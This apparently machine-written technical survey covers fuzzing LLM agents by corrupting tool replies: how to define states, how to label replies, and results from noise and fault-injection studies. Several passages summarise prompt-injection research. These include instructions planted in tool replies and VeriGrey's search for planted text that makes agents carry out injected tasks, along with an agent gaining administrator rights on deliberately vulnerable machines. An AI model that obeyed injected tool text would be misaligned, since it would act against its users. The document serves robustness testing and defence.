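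John Myhill and Anil Nerode applied this definition in 1957 to machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. They proved that if the definition sorts all possible strings into finitely many classes, a machine with finitely many states can accept the right strings and reject the rest, and the smallest such machine has exactly one state per class. Servers return more than a yes or no, so protocol researchers usually model them as *Mealy machines*, which produce an output for every input. The same definition works for Mealy machines.

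In an agent test, each input is the tester's decision to deliver the true tool reply or alter it in a particular way. The output is the agent's next call and the true reply to that call. This treats the agent and its tools as one system.

An agent may act differently each time it reads the same transcript, so the definition has to compare probabilities. Two histories *h* and *h*′ lead to the same state if, for every series of alterations *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ and every series of outputs *o*₁, …, *o*ₖ,

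`P(o₁ … oₖ | h, a₁ … aₖ) = P(o₁ … oₖ | h′, a₁ … aₖ)`

Taken literally, this makes almost every history a state of its own. *RefactorBench* (2025) calls an agent stateful because its behavior depends on its accumulated actions and observations, and changing a single word in them can shift the model's probabilities slightly. A tester therefore has to ignore small differences and group similar outputs, for example by treating all repeated searches as one kind of call. The states then no longer have sharp borders, because output A may be close enough to B, and B to C, while A and C are too far apart.

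A tester can't try every continuation, and each comparison takes repeated runs. A tester needs nearly 400 runs from each history to reliably distinguish a 50% retry rate from a 60% one, but only a handful to distinguish 10% from 90%. With only a few hundred runs in total, a tester can treat two histories as different states only if the agent behaves very differently after them.

### From a reply to a label

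A reply label is a short symbol that a tester uses to represent a reply. Some tools supply one. Web services return HTTP status codes, whose first digit is 2 for success, 4 for a problem with the request and 5 for a server failure. Results in the Model Context Protocol can carry a yes-or-no flag, `isError`, that marks failed calls. Both are easy to read, but like Live555's 200, they can give the same label to replies that differ in important ways. A search that finds a flight at €240, one that finds a flight at €900 and one that finds nothing may all count as successes.

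More informative labels have to come from the text. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) sorted 87,140 steps from 10,515 agent runs in which four language models judged whether a code scanner's warnings were real. It used text patterns to produce 29 labels for what the agent was doing, such as tracing data through the code or recovering from an error. It then grouped each tool's steps by how similar their text was, which produced 36 labels that mostly reflected what the code was about, such as redirects or database queries. Both sets describe the steps correctly, and the better choice depends on what the tester wants to predict.

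A language model can also invent the labels. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable Linux machines. A language model reads all the runs and proposes categories, merges those that mean the same thing, then rereads each run and labels the action and the result of every step. The merging helps keep the labels consistent across runs. A result label such as `EXPLOITABLE_SUDO` combines how useful the output was with what it concerned.

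### Response codes in RESTler

RESTler, which Atlidakis and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, uses response codes without building a state graph from them. It tests HTTP web services, and it reads a service's specification to work out which requests produce something that other requests need. For example, if creating a blog post returns an ID that is needed to read the post, RESTler creates a post before it tries to read one.

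RESTler then lengthens its sequences one request at a time. *Empirical Comparison of Black-box Test Case Generation Tools for RESTful APIs* (2021) describes three ways it can do this. The most thorough appends every compatible request to every existing sequence, a faster one appends each request to at most one sequence, and the third picks both the request and the sequence at random. RESTler also reads the responses to avoid sequences that lead to errors, and it logs any status code that starts with 5 as a possible bug.

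*REST-ler* (2018) measured the effect of this feedback on a service for blog posts. When RESTler ignored the responses, 60% of the codes it received were refusals (codes that start with 40), and it generated over 4,600 tests in 1,750 seconds to cover about 150 lines of code. With feedback, the share of refusals fell to 26%, or to 20% when RESTler also used the dependencies between requests.

RESTler treats a refusal mainly as a sign that a sequence isn't worth extending, whereas AFLNet keeps the sequence if the refusal is new, such as LightFTP's reply to a wrong password. An agent tester could follow RESTler and avoid some runs by dropping corruptions that make the agent give up at once. But a tester who dropped every sequence containing an error would never see how the agent recovers from errors.

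Status codes also don't reliably show whether anything went wrong. *FuzzTheREST* (2024), which presents another fuzzer for web services, found six vulnerabilities in its case study and concluded that the codes alone can't be trusted to identify them.

### How quickly labels multiply

Suppose an agent has six tools, and the tester sorts each tool's replies into four outcomes: found, empty, refused and failed. That gives 24 labels. If the state is the last two labels, there are 24² = 576 possible states, and if it is the last three, there are 24³ = 13,824. A run with seven calls contains five triples of consecutive labels, so 100 runs can reach at most 500 of the 13,824 states, or 3.6%.

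Most combinations never occur, however. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, learned state machines from twelve public collections of recorded runs. One collection comes from SWE-agent, an agent that repairs software, and happens to use 24 symbols as well. The machine that Cho and colleagues learned from it has only 51 transitions. (They drop most transitions that appear only once.)

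Even 51 transitions take many runs to find. Cho and colleagues show that if each of *r* transitions appears in at least a share *p* of all runs, a tester will see every one of them with probability 1 − δ after

`N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ)`

runs. With 51 transitions, *p* = 1% and δ = 5%, this comes to 693. And that only guarantees seeing each transition once, which says little about what the agent usually does there. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), which fits a similar model to the tool calls of agents in ten simulated worlds, leaves out any state with fewer than 20 visits.

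An agent tester can therefore end up with too many states for the available runs, as AFLNet did on OpenSSH, and the agent tester has far fewer runs to work with.

### Where labels go wrong

This part uses invented runs of the Lisbon agent, whose user wants a flight for under €300, to show how labels can merge different states or split one state into several.

A run with a €240 flight and one with a €340 flight share the label "flight found", although they are in different states. A better label would record whether the price is within the budget, but the budget depends on the task. With a budget of €400, the two runs might well be in the same state. A rule written for the search tool alone can't make this distinction. Labelling is harder when the reply is a long document, because any sentence in it might matter later. The agent may also make the same next call after both flight replies and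 act differently only several calls later, which is why the definition covers whole continuations.

A wrong value in a normal-looking reply can make two different states look the same. In one run, a flight costs €336, while in another it costs €240 but the tester changes the reply to €336. The agent has read the same text in both runs, so it will choose its next call with the same probabilities. But if it looks up the price again, it will get €336 in the first run and €240 in the second. A label based only on the delivered replies can't distinguish these states, but the tester can include the true reply in the label.

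The replies in a single run can't identify the state when the tool itself is at fault. Dar describes a search tool in regular use that silently failed to process valid search patterns and returned "no matches found" for searches that should have succeeded. No single run looked broken, because the agents tried something else and often finished their tasks. The fault became visible only when clustering grouped the many identical failed searches from across the runs.

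Order causes the opposite mistake of treating one state as two. An agent that checks the baggage rules and then the hotel prices learns the same facts as one that checks them in reverse, but the sequence of labels differs. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) models a task as steps of which only some must come in a fixed order. It tracks which steps remain and which of them are allowed next. In its worked example, step 1 comes first, steps 2 and 3 can follow in either order, and step 4 can't come before step 2. After step 1, the model gives step 3 a probability of about one half. If the agent then jumps to step 4, the model allows this only as noise and gives it a very small probability.

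Identifying states by sets of replies, ignoring their order, leaves far fewer states. Five lookups that can come in any order produce 326 histories, counting unfinished ones, but only 32 sets. Sets are wrong where a step changes something, since a seat map from before a booking isn't the same as one from after it. A language model may also react differently to the same facts in another order, which a tester can check by comparing the model's next calls.

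Some long-running agents replace the early part of their transcript with a summary. If the summary leaves out a timeout from the third call, that timeout can no longer influence the model, but it remains in the tester's log. Labels based on the full log would then give different labels to histories that the agent can't tell apart. If the summary leaves out a booking, the airline's database still contains it, but the agent can't tell this history from one without a booking and may book the same flight again. A tester should therefore label the agent's state from the text that the model currently receives, and the tools' state from the full log.

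### What a label is worth

If a label identifies the state, knowing more about the history shouldn't help to predict what the agent does next. Entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, turns this into a test. For outcomes with probabilities *p*, it is

`H = −Σ p × log₂ p`

A certain outcome has 0 bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit.

Suppose a tester has 100 runs in which the agent has just received an empty search result. In 50 of them, it searches again, and in the other 50 it does something else. The uncertainty is 1 bit. The tester then notices that half of the runs included a timeout earlier on. After a timeout, the agent searched again in 45 of 50 runs, and without one, in only 5 of 50. Within each group, the uncertainty is

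`−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits`

Knowing whether a timeout occurred earlier removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty, so the label "empty search result" had merged two states. Splitting it into "empty, no timeout so far" and "empty, after a timeout" fixes this.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) uses labels of this kind. It rates an agent's situation on five levels, from safe to violated. The rating depends partly on how much data the agent has been exposed to, which can only increase, so the current level summarises much of the past. In 285 runs with 2,375 transitions, an agent at the safe level had a 54% chance of staying there at the next step, and one at the mild level had a 13% chance of jumping straight to a violation.

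This test can mislead because almost any split of a small sample seems to reduce uncertainty. If the tester divides the 100 runs into 50 random pairs, about half the pairs will agree by chance and have 0 bits of uncertainty, while the rest will have 1 bit. The average falls to about 0.5 bits, nearly as low as with the timeout. The tester can avoid this by estimating the rates from some runs and measuring the uncertainty on others.

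Another safeguard is to charge for each extra rate that a split requires. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits state models to agent runs, does this with the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

`ΔAIC = −2 × (gain in log-likelihood) + 2 × (number of extra rates)`

A negative result means that the extra history is worth including. In the invented runs, including the timeout raises the log-likelihood by 36.8 and adds one rate, so the result is −71.6. Including the random pairs raises it by about 34.7 but adds 49 rates, so the result is about +29 and the pairs are not worth including.

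*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tested this on simulated data. In 15 collections, the next step depended on the last two labels, and the AIC detected this every time. A separate check, which compares only how long runs take to succeed, missed it every time. In 30 collections where the next step depended only on the latest label, the two checks together raised no false alarms. The method has not yet been shown to work on raw logs from real agents.

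The simpler model may also be accepted just because there are too few runs. With 24 labels, predicting the next label from the latest one requires estimating 552 rates, and predicting it from the last two requires 13,248. The longer history would have a better AIC only if it raised the log-likelihood by more than 12,696, the number of extra rates. Testing one named feature at a time, such as an earlier timeout, is more realistic.

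An average in bits can also hide differences in rare situations. Between 4% and 14% of the verdicts in Dar's data came right after a failed search or file read. In those cases, three of the four models called the code vulnerable 38% of the time, compared with 47% to 50% otherwise. If a tenth of the verdicts follow a failed lookup, the label reduces overall uncertainty by only about 0.003 bits, even though the failure clearly made a difference.

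The agent's next call may not be the best thing to predict when choosing which reply to corrupt. A label can perfectly predict that the agent will check the baggage rules without helping to predict whether it would believe a false price. The tester can use the same calculation to predict whether the agent fails after a corruption, but this requires runs with corrupted replies in each situation.

### State machines learned from agents' runs

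Cho and colleagues reduce every message in a run to a symbol, such as the name of the tool in a call. They arrange the recorded sequences in a tree and merge all nodes that have the same latest symbol. The latest symbol alone therefore determines the state. There is one state per symbol plus a start state, so the twelve machines, with 6 to 42 symbols each, have 7 to 43 states.

On runs that Cho and colleagues had held back, the machines could follow at least 99.7% of the steps on average. A machine with a single state that allows everything would score 100% on that test, so it is more impressive that the machines rejected at least 99.9% of runs whose steps had been shuffled. They were worse at detecting a missing step. On telecom tasks from tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 39% of runs with one step removed still passed, so a tester couldn't rely on such a machine to tell whether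 an agent had skipped a check.

Cho and colleagues also measured the uncertainty about the next symbol, in bits, given none, one, two or three of the symbols before it:

| Collection | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (software repair) | 2.16 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SWE-smith (software repair) | 1.98 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mind2Web (tasks on websites) | 1.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

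The latest symbol removes between half and two-thirds of the uncertainty, and earlier ones remove less. (Extra context can't really increase uncertainty, so the rise from 0.74 to 0.79 shows how rough the estimates are.)

But older symbols also help predict the next one. On SWE-agent, predictions from the latest symbol alone were correct 65.7% of the time, compared with 49.1% for always guessing the most common symbol. A small neural network that could read up to 50 earlier symbols reached 85.0%. On tau2-bench's airline tasks, it reached 79.6%, compared with 69.2% for the latest symbol alone. Cho and colleagues also report 100% accuracy from the latest symbol on SWE-smith, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.63 bits of uncertainty in the table.

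Their symbols contain little about the tool replies. In their printed tau2-bench example, a reply becomes a symbol that means only "text from a tool", regardless of which tool replied or what it returned. That symbol is easy to predict after a tool call, so some of the accuracy comes simply from replies following calls. Once the reply has arrived, the machine no longer records which tool was called. These results show that agents' actions follow regular patterns, but they don't measure how much can be learned from the replies.

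The machines' states helped Cho and colleagues predict failure when combined with details such as message lengths and error rates. Given one failed and one successful run from the telecom tasks, their classifier ranked the failed run as riskier 94% of the time. On tau2-bench, however, successful and failed runs produced machines with the same states and transitions, and only the frequency with which agents used them differed. A fuzzer that saves only runs with new transitions would therefore have saved none of the failed runs.

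How finely a method divides states can greatly affect its predictions. From the same SWE-agent runs, Cho and colleagues' rule produced 25 states, while another method, which merges points only if their next two steps can be the same, produced 333. A third, which merges very little unless given examples of impossible runs, had produced 59,510 when it ran out of time. Its predictions were worse than those made without any history (4.28 bits of error, against 2.85), because most of its states had too few visits to support good predictions.

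Alergia, the algorithm that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use, comes closest to the formal definition. It also starts from a tree of label sequences, but it merges two points only if what happened after them looks statistically alike. It can therefore keep two histories apart even when their latest labels are the same. To do so, it needs the rates of some next step to differ by more than

`√(½ × ln(2/ε)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)`

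where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of visits and ε sets how strict the test is. At ε = 0.005, the value that Cho and colleagues chose when they tried Alergia, two histories with 50 visits each must differ by 49 percentage points. The timeout example, with 90% and 10%, would pass. With ten visits each, the required difference exceeds 100 points, so the algorithm would always merge them. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues learned each of their models from 20 runs. Unless their test was much less strict, they could rarely have separated histories with the same latest label.

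The models that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues learned still proved useful. In one scenario, the agent discovers that it may run any command as administrator. In the model, it takes advantage of this at once in only 30% of cases and otherwise keeps exploring. They also used models learned from a stronger agent to advise a weaker one. Without advice, the weaker agent gained administrator rights in 3 of 60 runs. With advice in three fixed forms, it did so in at most 5 of 60, but with a dynamic form it did so in 17. This is evidence that the labels capture something relevant to the task, although the weaker agent was attacking machines that the stronger one had already explored.

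Dar's results are less encouraging for a tester who wants to track states. Knowing which of the 29 behaviours an agent was currently showing reduced the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits, which is still equivalent to about ten equally likely options. Also knowing the previous behaviour removed at most another 0.02 bits.

The user's task may be a large part of what these labels leave out. Two different models working on the same warning scored 0.58 for similarity in their mix of behaviours, where 1 means identical, while one model working on two different warnings scored 0.29. The task is in the transcript from the start and influences every call, but a sequence of reply labels doesn't include it. A tester who pools runs from many tasks to get enough data may therefore be merging states that differ from the first message.

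## Experiments on agents with altered tool replies

Reply labels can guide a tester only if the agent reacts differently to the same corruption in different situations. The simplest way to check this is to inject the same fault at different points in a run and compare the results. Most researchers have varied the type of fault, the model or the tool instead, so their results provide only indirect evidence.

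### Early, middle and late noise

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compares noise from users with noise from tools, where noise is any disturbance that makes a task harder but leaves it solvable. User noise makes requests vague or contradictory, for example. Tool noise makes calls fail, or makes replies incomplete, wrong, misleading or padded with irrelevant text. Wang and colleagues added the noise to existing benchmarks, including the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench and questions that take several searches to answer. A language model generates the noise, using a prompt they tuned to lower a strong agent's performance as much as possible.

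The researchers tested 24 models. In the results they list for τ²-bench, the average success rate was 64% without noise, 56% with user noise and 42% with tool noise. They suggest that tool noise did more damage because a model can often guess what a user meant but has only the tool replies as evidence of what happened in the tools. Failed calls were the most damaging kind of tool noise, and incomplete or padded replies did less damage.

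For the timing test, Wang and colleagues divided each run into early, middle and late stages and varied which stage received the noise. The main comparison covers models from four families: Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and LongCat. For most of the models, noise did more damage in the middle stage than at either end. Wang and colleagues offer a possible explanation. An agent is still cautious early on because it knows little, and late in a run it has few choices left. In the middle, it makes firm decisions based on what it has read, so it easily mistakes noise for fact.

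This is evidence that timing matters, but it is hard to tell how much because the main text gives neither the size of the difference nor the kinds of noise tested. The explanation is also untested. The middle of a run may contain the replies that matter most. For example, an airline agent might identify the customer, look up the booking, change it and then read a confirmation. A false detail in the booking can lead to a wrong change, while a failed identity check might stop the run before any damage, and a false confirmation arrives after the change. In that case, the harm depends on the content of the reply, and its position is only a rough guide to that content.

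Even a large effect of timing wouldn't show that a tester needs reply labels, because the tester could aim for the middle of each run, using undisturbed runs to estimate where that is. Labels would help only if corruptions at the same stage have different effects depending on what the tools have returned so far, and comparing three stages can't show that.

### Faults that miss their target

Kraishan varied the type of fault rather than its position. Three of the four types are loud: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter, which makes the tool reject the call. The fourth, a wrong value, is quiet. The faults also fired at different points, because two of them had to wait until the agent called a particular tool:

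| Fault | Trials in which it fired | Median step | Agent treated the reply as a problem | Agent recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 99% | 2 | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Wrong value | 97% | 2 | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| Missing tool | 71% | 5 | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 74% | 5 | 91.2% | 59.2% |

"Recovered" means that the tools' data ended up the same as in an undisturbed run of the same task by the same model. Two undisturbed runs agreed in 63.3% of cases, and only the missing tool lowered recovery clearly below that rate.

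The missing tool fired later than the timeout, but this is unlikely to be why it did more harm. The renamed parameter fired at the same median step as the missing tool, yet agents recovered from it about as often as from a timeout. Agents also noticed loud faults equally often at both median steps. These comparisons suggest that the type of fault mattered more than whether it fired around step 2 or step 5, but testing the same fault at both steps would give stronger evidence.

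The recovery figures also understate the harm done by wrong values because they compare only the data stored in the tools. An agent that reads a false price and repeats it to the user can still count as recovered. The apparent effect of a fault's position may therefore depend on whether the tester checks stored data or the agent's final message.

Kraishan has released the full trajectories, so another researcher could sort the trials by the step at which the fault occurred, but the result would be hard to interpret. The earliest step at which a fault could occur depended on the number of user turns in the task, so later faults tend to come from longer tasks. Runs also stopped after 15 tool calls, which left fewer calls to recover from a late fault. This limit ended 31.7% of the trials with a renamed parameter, compared with 24.8% of those with a timeout and 23.2% of those without a fault.

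Of Kraishan's 1,920 trials, 1,536 were meant to contain a fault, but 226 of these didn't. In 211 of the 226, the planned fault was a missing tool or a renamed parameter. Kraishan had picked the affected tool from the benchmark's reference solution, but the agent didn't call that tool at or after the chosen step. Leaving out the 226 trials was reasonable, since the agent had no fault to react to, but the remaining results for these two faults describe only runs in which the agent did call the chosen tool at or after that step.

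A guided search would probably miss more often, because it would aim at a particular reply in a particular situation. If only half of the runs reach the target, each test takes two runs on average. AFLNet largely avoids this problem by replaying recorded requests to a server that reacts the same way each time.

An agent tester can do something similar by starting from a recorded history. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, took trajectories from ToolBench, a large collection of tasks that use web services, and cut them off at intermediate steps. They then added a fault at the end of each shortened history and let the model under test continue from there, so every run contained its fault.

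Some of these faults consisted of a mistaken tool call and its result, so the model appeared to have made the mistake itself. The call used the wrong tool, left out its arguments, misnamed an argument or gave an argument the wrong value. These mistakes lowered GPT-4o's task completion rate by 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the type. Wrong values were particularly harmful to the six open models, lowering their completion rates by 10.6 to 23.3 points. Xiong and colleagues observed that agents tended to trust the result of a call with wrong arguments and carry on.

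In another experiment, the last tool reply contained planted instructions. Between 7% and 99% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the aim of the instructions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

Xiong and colleagues report their results only by type of fault, though they could also have compared early cuts with late ones. Each experiment had 200 cases, and splitting them into two groups of 100 would usually reveal a difference of 20 percentage points, such as 60% against 40%, but not a much smaller one.

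Cutting trajectories has drawbacks too. The model may have to continue another model's history, including decisions it wouldn't have made. Xiong and colleagues also built their histories from successful runs, which leaves out situations that arise after an agent has gone wrong. If the earlier calls changed the tools' data, the tester has to restore that data as well as the transcript.

### Whether the truth arrives in time

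What the agent reads between a fault and its first use of the false information may matter more than the step at which the fault occurs. The experiments in *SSCBench* measure this with 120 cases from the simulated shop and airline of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, completed 1,191 runs with one of these faults:

- **Return date:** the tool gives an earlier date for a return flight. The outbound flight in the same reply shows that the date can't be right.
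- **Payment type:** the tool gives the wrong category of payment, but the reply still contains the correct payment identifier.
- **Item option:** the tool gives the wrong option for an item in an order. The agent can discover this by comparing the order with the shop's product record.
- **False success:** the tool confirms a change to a reservation but doesn't make it. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again.

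The table shows how often the agent relied on the false information, with one run per case and model. It separates runs by whether the agent had received the contrary evidence before it first used the affected fact.

| Fault | Evidence came before first use | Evidence came later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Return date | 149 of 149 | – |
| Payment type | 89 of 150 | – |
| Item option | 15 of 25 | 32 of 33 |
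| False success | 17 of 57 | 84 of 84 |

The agent relied on the false confirmation in all 84 runs where nothing in the transcript had yet contradicted it, which is hardly surprising. The 57 runs where the agent read the unchanged reservation in time are more informative, because it relied on the confirmation in only 17 of them.

GPT-5.6 Luna reread the reservation before relying on the confirmation in all 29 of its runs, and the fault misled it only once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never received the evidence contradicting the confirmation, and the fault misled it in all 30 runs. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that rereading the reservation made the difference.

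*SSCBench* compared 115 pairs of runs by four models, with and without an interface cue that encouraged agents to read the reservation again. Without the cue, the number of runs in which evidence arrived in time fell from 54 to 0, and the number in which the agent relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115. *SSCBench* cautions that the experiment doesn't isolate the arrival of evidence as the cause, but the results show that the same fault can have very different effects depending on what the agent tends to do next.

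For a tester choosing which reply to corrupt, this makes an agent's checking habits useful information. A good target would be a reply that the agent usually acts on without looking anything up again. Undisturbed runs can reveal such habits, and the habits seem fairly stable. Of 89 combinations of case and model with repeated runs, only 11 changed in whether the evidence arrived before first use, afterwards or never. (Two of the three models in this comparison ran at a temperature of 0, a setting that reduces random variation, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent.)

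The false return date misled the agent in every run, even though other information in the same reply contradicted it. Careful targeting would add nothing in this case, because a tester could corrupt the date wherever it appears and expect the same result.

Guiding a search also requires determining whether the corrupted reply caused the agent's mistake and when the agent first relied on it. The developers tested several automatic methods against human judgements. Even with a description of the fault, the best method located the exact point of first reliance in only 51% of the misled runs. It also reported reliance in 16 of 30 runs in which the agent had received a fault but had not relied on it. A search guided by these results would return to some situations because the method had wrongly reported reliance there.

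### Facts the agent could have checked

The content of a reply may be a better guide than its position. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarises documents, and a program that runs code. Plausible false content from a tool appeared in the agent's final answer an average of 68.0% of the time with web search, 40.1% with the summaries and 35.5% with code.

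Agents call tools partly to get information they lack, so repeating a tool's false answer isn't always a failure of the agent. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that each model had answered correctly without the tool. The false content still appeared in 56.4% of answers with web search, 26.8% with summaries and 33.5% with code. On a smaller set of search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 also repeated plausible falsehoods about half the time.

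How often agents accepted a false reply depended on its content. They accepted false answers more often for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change. In the arithmetic tasks, they accepted wrong results more often for logarithms and powers than for addition, and more often when the wrong number had the correct sign. They were much less likely to repeat far-fetched claims from search results, such as that the German chancellor is "11", and did so in 12.6% of cases.

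These differences suggest that agents are most vulnerable where they can't easily check a reply against what they already know. It might therefore help to label replies by the kind of information they contain, not only by whether the call succeeded. A tester could also favor corrupting replies with hard-to-check facts, without tracking the run's state.

Only one of Yang and colleagues' experiments has a clear order of steps. In 54 tasks, six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation, and both tools returned plausible falsehoods. The agents adopted 49% to 63% of the false content at each step, and their accuracy fell from over 98% to 20–26%. Neither the earlier nor the later reply was consistently more persuasive. But the lookup always came first and both replies were false, so the experiment can't separate the effect of position from that of the tool.

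How false content reaches an agent can strongly affect whether the agent adopts it. When the code tool returned a wrong number, six models adopted it in 40.2% of cases. When the user supplied the same output, they adopted it in 1.8%. The difference was small for search results and summaries. A tester therefore can't safely replace full agent runs with a simpler test that just puts the altered text in a prompt.

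Yang and colleagues also found that corrupted replies often led agents to make more tool calls, especially with the code tool. A fuzzer could make use of these extra calls because they are easy to detect, but they show only that the agent reacted, and it may still get the answer wrong. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted the wrong number in code tasks, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning at least 87.9% of the time and the correct value at least 64.2% of the time. Across all models, only 4.2% of final answers that adopted false content from search or code included a warning to the user.

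Kraishan's results also show that a change in an agent's behaviour is a poor predictor of the outcome. He paired three reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models changed their next call after a fault 10.4 percentage points more often but recovered no more often. A fuzzer that treats new calls as progress may therefore save many runs in which the agent took a different route to the same result.

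### A search guided by tool calls

VeriGrey comes closest to a guided search for which replies to corrupt, but it searches for text to plant in replies and uses the agent's tool calls as feedback. Böhme and Roychoudhury, who developed AFLNet with Pham, also helped develop VeriGrey.

As mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues tested this feedback with GPT-4.1 by switching it off. The version without feedback saves every text, not only those that lead to new sequences of calls, and makes one variant of each instead of up to three. The table breaks the results down by difficulty and shows the share of planted tasks that the agent carried out at least once:

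| Difficulty of the planted task | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1% | 79.1% |
| Medium | 30.1% | 20.2% |
| Hard | 43.3% | 21.6% |
| All | 70.7% | 59.6% |

On average, feedback led to about one more success per user task, out of 8.7 planted tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran one campaign per user task for each version and give no margins of error for these averages, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

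It is also unclear how selective the rule was. If VeriGrey compares the calls' arguments as well as the tools' names, two slightly different emails count as different calls, and almost any run that sends an email can look new. VeriGrey would then save nearly every text, much like the version without feedback. More of the gain would have to come from the extra variants, or from the tool calls shown to the language model that writes them. AFLNet had a similar problem on OpenSSH, where almost every run seemed to reveal new transitions.

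The result may not carry over to ordinary faults, because VeriGrey looks for security flaws rather than failures to recover. A planted task can require up to twenty steps, and the tool calls show how many the agent has completed. If the agent opens a file that the task needs but stops there, VeriGrey can save the planted text and build on it, just as a greybox fuzzer builds on an input that gets past one more branch. A false flight price offers fewer partial successes, because the agent's single decision to believe the price or check it can settle the outcome. Feedback from tool calls seems more promising for failures that develop over several steps, such as when an agent retries a booking after a false timeout, receives a second confirmation and then cancels the wrong ticket.

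The test of feedback alone also used only GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. Zhang and colleagues compared the complete tool, VeriGrey, with a simpler blackbox fuzzer on other models too. VeriGrey's advantage was 33.0 percentage points with GPT-4.1, 14.1 with Qwen-3 235B and 10.6 with Gemini-2.5-Flash. Feedback could also contribute less on the latter two models, but the comparison doesn't measure its effect separately.

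ChainFuzzer, another fuzzer for agents, also uses traces of tool calls. Like VeriGrey, it is a precedent for learning from an agent's actions but does not establish whether the tools' replies would be a useful signal.

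## Choosing the next tool reply to corrupt, step by step

No published system appears to use the tool replies from earlier runs to choose which reply to corrupt next. The procedure described here is therefore put together from parts of the protocol fuzzers and ideas from a fault injector for distributed systems. Apparently no one has tested this combination on agents.

Existing tools for agents do some of this. *ReliabilityBench* draws a random number at every tool call to decide whether to inject a fault and which kind. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a language model reads a task together with its simulated tool replies and suggests about five alterations, such as an error or a partial reply, prioritizing critical decision points. The model bases its suggestions on the written scenario, not on how an agent reacted to earlier alterations.

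In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a language model acts as an auditor that simulates the tools, adapts to the behaviour of the model under test, and can roll the conversation back to try something else. Each auditor has its own starting instructions and works independently, so it adapts only within its own audit, and the auditors don't build up a shared record of situations. VeriGrey uses earlier runs to choose what to plant in a reply, but not to choose which reply to corrupt.

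### A precedent in distributed systems

The closest precedent is Legolas, which Wu, Pan and Huang present in *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems* (2024). Legolas injects errors and delays into distributed systems. In one such system, ZooKeeper, a tester could inject an error into any of hundreds to thousands of operations per second, and ZooKeeper would tolerate most of these errors. Legolas groups the operations by what the system is doing at the time, such as writing to a log or saving a copy of its data. It infers these states from branches in the source code and assumes that faults in the same state tend to have similar effects.

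Legolas injects at most one fault per run. It focuses on one state per run, taking the states in turn, and gives each state a budget of five faults. When all the budgets are used up, it resets them. It restarts the system for every run but keeps its counts between runs.

Wu and colleagues used Legolas to find 20 new bugs in six widely used systems. They then tested how many of those bugs could be found with other rules for choosing when to inject a fault. Injecting only when the system entered a new state found eight, random injection found three, and trying every injection point in order found one. This comparison favours Legolas, because the other rules got no credit for bugs that Legolas had missed. Still, the new-state rule found more bugs than random injection, which suggests that even a simple use of states can help.

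*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that the principle of choosing faults by state carries over to coding agents, but the rate of bugs found does not. It rates the Legolas study as "directional" evidence, which is weaker than the "strong" rating it gives some other work.

An agent tester gains less from grouping within a run, because a typical run has only about seven tool replies. The benefit would have to come from reaching situations that few runs contain. The tester also has to build the states from reply labels instead of source code.

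### The procedure

In this procedure, a *situation* is a point in a run where a tool has returned a reply and the tester hasn't yet delivered it to the agent. The tester identifies each situation by the reply's label and any earlier events that seem important, such as a refused booking.

1. Run the agent several times on the task with true replies. Save every call and reply, along with the tools' data at each step.
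2. Label the true replies and list the situations that occur.
3. For each situation, keep three counts modelled on AFLNet's: how many recorded runs reached it, how often the tester has chosen it, and how many of those choices led to new behaviour.
4. Use the counts to pick a situation.
5. Pick a recorded run that reached it, and restore the transcript and the tools to that point.
6. Corrupt the waiting reply and deliver it.
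7. Let the agent continue with live tools until it finishes.
8. Check the outcome, compare the run with earlier ones, update the counts, and go back to step 4.

New behaviour means a transition between true-reply labels that no earlier run contains. Delivered replies don't count.

The procedure corrupts only one reply per run, for the same reasons Wu and colleagues give for injecting one fault per run in Legolas. With repeated faults, a system may simply break as expected, and it is hard to tell which fault caused which symptom. They also tried multiple faults per run on ZooKeeper, but this made the search more efficient for only one bug.

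### One round with a booking agent

Suppose the tester has recorded 40 clean runs of the Lisbon agent and then made 30 corrupted ones. The only fault is a timeout error in place of the true reply. The table covers three situations, with invented counts:

| Situation | Clean runs that reached it | Times chosen | Choices with new behaviour | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search has found a flight | 40 | 12 | 2 | 0.92 |
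| Booking confirmed at the first attempt | 31 | 12 | 4 | 1.09 |
| Booking confirmed after an earlier refusal | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1.40 |

The value comes from the formula that AFLNetLegion uses, applied to a flat list of situations:

`value = new / chosen + √(2 × ln(total choices) / chosen)`

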